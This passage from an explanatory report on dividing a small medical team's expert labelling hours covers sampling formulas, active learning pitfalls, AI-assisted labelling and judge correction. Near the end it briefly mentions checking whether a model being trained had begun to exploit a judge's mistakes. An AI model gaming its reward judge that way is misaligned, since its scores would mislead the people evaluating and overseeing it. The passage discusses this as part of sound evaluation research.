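Choosing cases for diversity can also turn up useless ones. Melo and colleagues warn that their method may favor nonsensical prompts if these are scattered far apart in the model's representations. If doctors can skip such messages, each one takes them only a few seconds. An automatic filter would save that time, but it might also remove real messages from people who are confused or struggling to write.

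### Confident mistakes

Dasgupta and Hsu also give an example in which uncertainty sampling never corrects a mistake, however many labels it gets. In medical terms, suppose a model ranks messages by how urgent they sound and learns a cutoff above which people should go to hospital:

| Messages, from least to most urgent-sounding | Share of all messages | Should go to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45% | None |
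| Fairly mild | 5% | All |
| Borderline | 5% | The more urgent-sounding half |
| Urgent | 45% | All |

The first few randomly chosen messages will probably all come from the two large groups, so the first cutoff falls between them, in the borderline group. After that, doctors label only messages near the cutoff. The cutoff eventually settles in the middle of the borderline group, with 5% of all messages on the wrong side. A lower cutoff would put only 2.5% on the wrong side, but the model predicts with high confidence that fairly mild messages don't need hospital care, so no doctor ever sees one.

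Training several reward models may not help, because they learn from the same labels and could all make the same confident mistake, leaving $U$ close to zero. A diversity term doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it has a better chance of finding the missed group, but only if those messages look different from the ones the doctors have labelled.

The most dependable remedy is to choose some cases at random, including from branches that look pure. Finding rare mistakes this way takes many labels. If a missed group makes up 1% of messages, 100 random labels have a 63% chance of including at least one message from it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300. Nearly all of these labels will match what the model already predicts.

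The team should also record how likely the method was to choose each case. A case with a one-in-five chance of selection can then count five times in training, which restores the natural mix of messages. But cases with very small chances get very large weights, so a few labels can dominate the result. Weighting also can't make up for cases that had no chance of selection.

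## Dividing a fixed number of expert hours

Before a team chooses individual cases, it has to decide how many subtopics its experts will cover. If its doctors can give 100 hours in total, they could judge one or two messages in each of many subtopics, or study a few subtopics thoroughly. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they decide how many villages to visit and how many people to interview in each, and their answer is a useful starting point.

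### The two-stage rule

Suppose doctors score an assistant's answers from 0 to 1, and the team wants to know the average score across emergency care. It picks $n$ subtopics at random, then $m$ messages from each. The assistant does better on some subtopics than on others, and $B$ is the variance between the subtopics' true averages. It also does better on some messages than on others in the same subtopic, and $W$ is the variance within a subtopic. The estimated topic average then has a variance of

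$$V = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

More labels in the same subtopics reduce only the second term.

Opening a subtopic takes expert time $C$, because a doctor has to read the guidelines and settle what a good answer needs before judging any. Each label then takes time $c$. With a total of $T$, the team can afford $n = T/(C + mc)$ subtopics, so

$$V = \frac{(C+mc)\left(B+\frac{W}{m}\right)}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\left(CB + cW + mcB + \frac{CW}{m}\right)$$

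Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One rises with $m$ and the other falls, and their sum is lowest where they are equal:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

Suppose opening a subtopic takes 30 minutes and each label takes 10, about as long as experts took to rate an argument for LMCA. If $B$ is 0.01 and $W$ is 0.03, the best $m$ is $\sqrt{3 \times 3} = 3$. Each subtopic then takes an hour, so the doctors can cover 100 subtopics with three labels each.

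| Labels per subtopic | Subtopics | Total labels | Standard error of the topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 1.63 points |
| 2 | 120 | 240 | 1.44 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 1.41 points |
| 5 | 75 | 375 | 1.46 points |
| 10 | 46 | 460 | 1.68 points |

Collecting ten labels per subtopic instead of one triples the total number of labels but makes the estimate slightly worse. Anything from two to five labels per subtopic is nearly as good as three, so the team doesn't need to know $B$ and $W$ precisely.

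The best number depends heavily on the costs. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applies the rule to household surveys in developing countries. It recommends about 20 interviews per area, because listing the households in an area and travelling there costs about as much as 20 interviews, and people in the same area differ from each other nearly as much as people in general do. The best number also depends on the kind of label. If doctors only pass or fail each answer and 80% pass, the total variance is 0.16. With $B$ still at 0.01, $W$ is 0.15 and the best $m$ rises to about seven.

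The formula can also give a number of subtopics larger than the number that exist. In that case, according to the university lecture *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), the survey should include every group. If emergency care had only 60 subtopics, opening them all would take 30 hours and leave time for seven labels in each. Differences between subtopics would then add no sampling error, and the standard error would fall to 0.85 points.

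### Estimating one subtopic

Three labels are too few to say much about chest pain by itself. A better estimate combines them with the topic average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{subtopic average} + (1-w) \times \text{topic average}, \qquad w = \frac{B}{B + W/m}$$

With three labels, $w$ is 0.5. If the chest-pain answers average 0.55 and the whole topic averages 0.75, the best estimate for chest pain is 0.65. The typical error is about 7 points, compared with 10 points for either average alone. With one label, $w$ would be 0.25, and with ten it would be 0.77.

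This adjustment treats chest pain as a random subtopic. If a doctor has reason to think the assistant is unusually bad at chest pain, she should label more cases rather than let the topic average pull a low score up.

The two-stage rule also assumes that the team mainly wants the topic average. *Optimal allocation for equal probability two-stage design* (Molefe, 2022) considers surveys that need an estimate for each small area as well. If the team wanted a standard error of 5 points for every subtopic it opened, without using the topic average to improve the estimates, it would need 12 labels per subtopic, and 100 hours would cover only 40 subtopics.

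### Rare and severe cases

An average gives a missed overdose no more weight than an awkward answer about a sprained ankle. If overdoses are one of 400 subtopics and doctors review 100 chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that no doctor reviews overdoses.

The team can set aside hours for dangerous subtopics before it applies the rule. Twenty hours would cover nine labels in each of ten dangerous subtopics. The other 80 hours would cover three labels in each of 80 ordinary subtopics, and the standard error of their average would rise only from 1.41 to 1.58 points. Even if none of the 90 answers from the dangerous subtopics contained a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be about 3%, so these labels can reveal common failures but can't rule out rare ones.

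### More prompts or more labels per prompt

The rule minimizes the error in an average, not a reward model's error on new cases. The formula counts three easy chest-pain verdicts as three labels, even if the second and third add little. It has no term for transfer. Three labels are wasteful if a model can learn most of what it needs about a subtopic from one, but they may be too few if it needs several contrasting cases to learn where the exceptions are.

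Experiments that train models on different divisions of the same budget are more relevant, though they vary the number of prompts and responses rather than subtopics. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) spread 48,000 ranked responses over different numbers of prompts. A small Llama model scored 55.2 with two responses to each of 24,000 prompts, 55.9 with three to each of 16,000, and 57.5 with four to each of 12,000. They concluded that adding responses to each prompt helps more than adding prompts.

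This experiment is weak evidence about how to divide doctors' time. Song and colleagues counted every response as one unit of work, but a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, while a ranking of two contains one. The 12,000 prompts with four responses each therefore supplied three times as many comparisons as the 24,000 prompts with two. Reward models both ranked the responses and scored the results. All the prompts came from one collection, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar topics.

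A study of search engines suggests the opposite. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the number of labelled passages fixed and compared labelling one passage for every query with labelling two for half of the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. The quality of the top results fell as the number of passages per query rose. The paper recommends covering more queries when labels are expensive.

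The results may differ because another label on the same prompt helps if it adds a new contrast. A third response to a message may differ from the first two in ways that matter, while a second relevant passage may mostly repeat the first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports this explanation. Its reward models learned more from comparing responses to different prompts than from comparing responses to the same prompt, and the benefit was significant when responses to the same prompt were too similar. However, those labels also came from a reward model, and a doctor may find it harder to compare an answer about chest pain with one about a rash than to compare two answers to the same question.

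### Second opinions on the same case

The team could also spend extra labels on having several doctors judge one answer. If $D$ is the part of $W$ that comes from doctors disagreeing about the same case, and $k$ doctors judge each case, the variance becomes

$$V = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W-D}{nm} + \frac{D}{nmk}$$

A second opinion reduces only the last term, while a new case in the same subtopic reduces the last two. If both take ten minutes, the new case is the better use of time. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that one rating for each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents.

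Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to contradict this. They simulated tests of two models using datasets in which many people had rated each item for qualities such as toxicity or offensiveness. The smallest budget that reliably distinguished the models almost always had more than ten raters per item. But the measures that benefited most from extra raters were those that compare a model with the full spread of opinion. A later study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), found that accounting for each rater's habits across items increases both the required budget and the number of raters.

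Doctors who apply one written policy should mostly label new cases, while a developer studying the range of opinion needs many people to judge the same answer.

### A pilot that tests transfer

The team can estimate $B$ and $W$ from its first labels. Suppose doctors label four messages in each of 20 random subtopics, which takes about 23 hours. The team estimates $W$ as the average variance within the subtopics, and $B$ as the variance of the 20 subtopic averages minus $W/4$. If the averages have a variance of 0.0175 and $W$ is 0.03, $B$ is 0.01.

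With only 20 subtopics, the standard error of $B$ is about 0.006. Changing $B$ by one standard error in either direction would put the best $m$ between 2.4 and 4.7, which is precise enough because the optimum is so flat. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) say in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* that clinical researchers often have similarly uncertain estimates, and they suggest an internal pilot when no good estimates exist. An internal pilot is the first part of the study itself, so its labels still count.

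Too few subtopics can leave a pilot too imprecise, however many labels each one has. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* gives a comparable example with 14 groups of people. If 10% of the variance lies between groups, 51 people per group are enough to keep the likely error to 10 points, but no group size is enough if the share is 15%.

A second doctor should also judge a sample of the pilot cases, to estimate $D$. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, warns that adding items doesn't help when the problem is disagreement between raters. AI judges can also disagree a great deal. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed a safety test in which the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and the wording of the prompt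 for less than 0.5%. Messing also used a 30-item pilot to plan a multiple-choice test. Repeating every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the planned design on the same budget.

The pilot should then test whether the labels transfer. The team trains a judge on 15 of the 20 subtopics, tests it on the other five, and repeats this until it has tested on every subtopic once. It also spends another six hours collecting about 20 labels from a different topic, such as whether medicines are safe to take together, and tests the judge on those. In both tests, the team compares the judge's scores with the doctors' before and after training. If training helps on new subtopics but not on medicines, the doctors have to spend some of the remaining hours on medicines. If it helps about equally on both, they can leave more topics unlabelled.

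The same labels allow a rough test of how to divide the hours. Labeling four examples in each of eight subtopics takes 560 minutes, as does labeling one example in each of 14 subtopics. The team can train one judge on each set, compare the judges on the held-out subtopics, and repeat this with different random sets. With so few labels, the test would detect only a large difference. A strong AI model could label in the doctor's place in a larger trial, although its $B$ and $W$ may differ from a real doctor's.

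### Sending only some cases to people

An AI can also give many of the real labels, leaving the doctors to judge the cases that it probably gets wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset and trained a reward model on the results. They looked for pairs where the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o's label or barely agreed with it. They automatically reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement and sent the next group to people. In the following round of training, they dropped the doubtful AI labels and counted each human label several times.

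On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of them. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs added only about one or two points.

Choosing which pairs humans label wasn't enough by itself. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with the full method but 75.8% when the researchers kept the doubtful AI labels and counted each human label once. A few good labels can have little effect when mixed with many bad ones.

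The accuracies look suspiciously high. Le and colleagues trained a model directly on people's labels for the helpfulness part of this data, and it reached only 72.6%, so Xu and colleagues probably used cleaner labels or an easier test. The method also misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them too. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A medical team should check many more, especially in dangerous subtopics.

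*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which an online retailer used for labelling under written rules, sends each item to an AI that answers quickly, a slower one that reasons first, or a person. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives every item a probability of receiving each type of label and chooses the probabilities that minimize the variance of the final estimate, much like the two-stage rule. Adding AI labels does not always help, even when they cost almost nothing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small checked set hardly improved a reward model, while checked and filtered pairs improved it steadily.

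### Using experts to correct a judge

When the goal is to measure an assistant rather than train one, doctors can correct a cheap judge's scores instead of replacing them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a small expert sample to learn how judge scores corresponded to expert scores, then used this to correct the judge's scores on thousands of other answers. GPT-5 stood in for the expert and cost 16 times as much as the judge. With expert labels for 5% of the answers, the corrected scores ranked pairs of assistants correctly 99% of the time, at one-fourteenth of the cost of using the expert for every answer.

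Similar algebra to the two-stage rule shows how to split this budget. If the judge's scores contribute a variance of $a/N$ and the expert's labels contribute $b/M$, and an expert label costs $R$ times as much as a judge score, the best ratio is

$$\frac{M}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{aR}}$$

At 5% expert labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the correction. That makes $b/a$ about 0.45, so the most precise score would have come from a share of expert labels closer to 17%.

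The correction doesn't always transfer. It worked for three other assistants but failed for one that the researchers had told to be unhelpful. That assistant's true scores averaged 0.31 lower than the corrected judge predicted. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a small expert sample in every new setting, and a new correction if the average error isn't close to zero. For the medical team, each new topic would be a new setting.

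### Stronger models in the role of the expert

Real experts are too expensive for researchers to try many ways of using them, so Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had stronger models stand in for the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B in writing short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5 in planning experiments for AI alignment research. The stronger model wrote a detailed critique of a piece of work and scored it out of 100. A weak judge, built on the same model that was being trained, learned from these critiques and supplied most of the rewards.

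Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with the expert judging everything} - \text{starting score}}$$

Having the expert judge everything took on the order of 100,000 critiques.

| How the weak judge learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
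| No expert guidance | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on expert critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer critiques | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Training on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics helped the weaker model but not Haiku, which did as well with the original grading instructions. Narrower rubrics for each story prompt hardly improved the stories, although Ye and Benton didn't search for the best of these as they had with the general ones.

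Writing a general rubric took only ten expert critiques. Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics, which took 800 or more, and into checking whether the model had started to exploit the judge's mistakes, which took about 100 each time. A budget that covers only training labels would leave out most of this work.

The form of the feedback mattered more than which pieces of work the expert saw. A judge trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps, while one trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. Choosing work on which the weak judge was uncertain, or disagreed with the expert, was no better than choosing at random.

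The timing of the critiques also mattered. A judge that had seen critiques of only the model's early stories couldn't produce the full improvement, even when training restarted from the beginning, but judges updated with critiques of later stories could. A medical team should therefore save some of its 100 hours for reviewing answers that the assistant gives after training has changed it.

These experiments cover two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The expert was also a single model, whose feedback is unusually consistent, and doctors would disagree with each other more. Even apart from these limits, the amount of feedback used is discouraging for a small team. At ten minutes per critique, 100 hours would produce 600 critiques, while the rubric method for stories used about 3,000 and the smallest training run started with 3,000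 and then added more.
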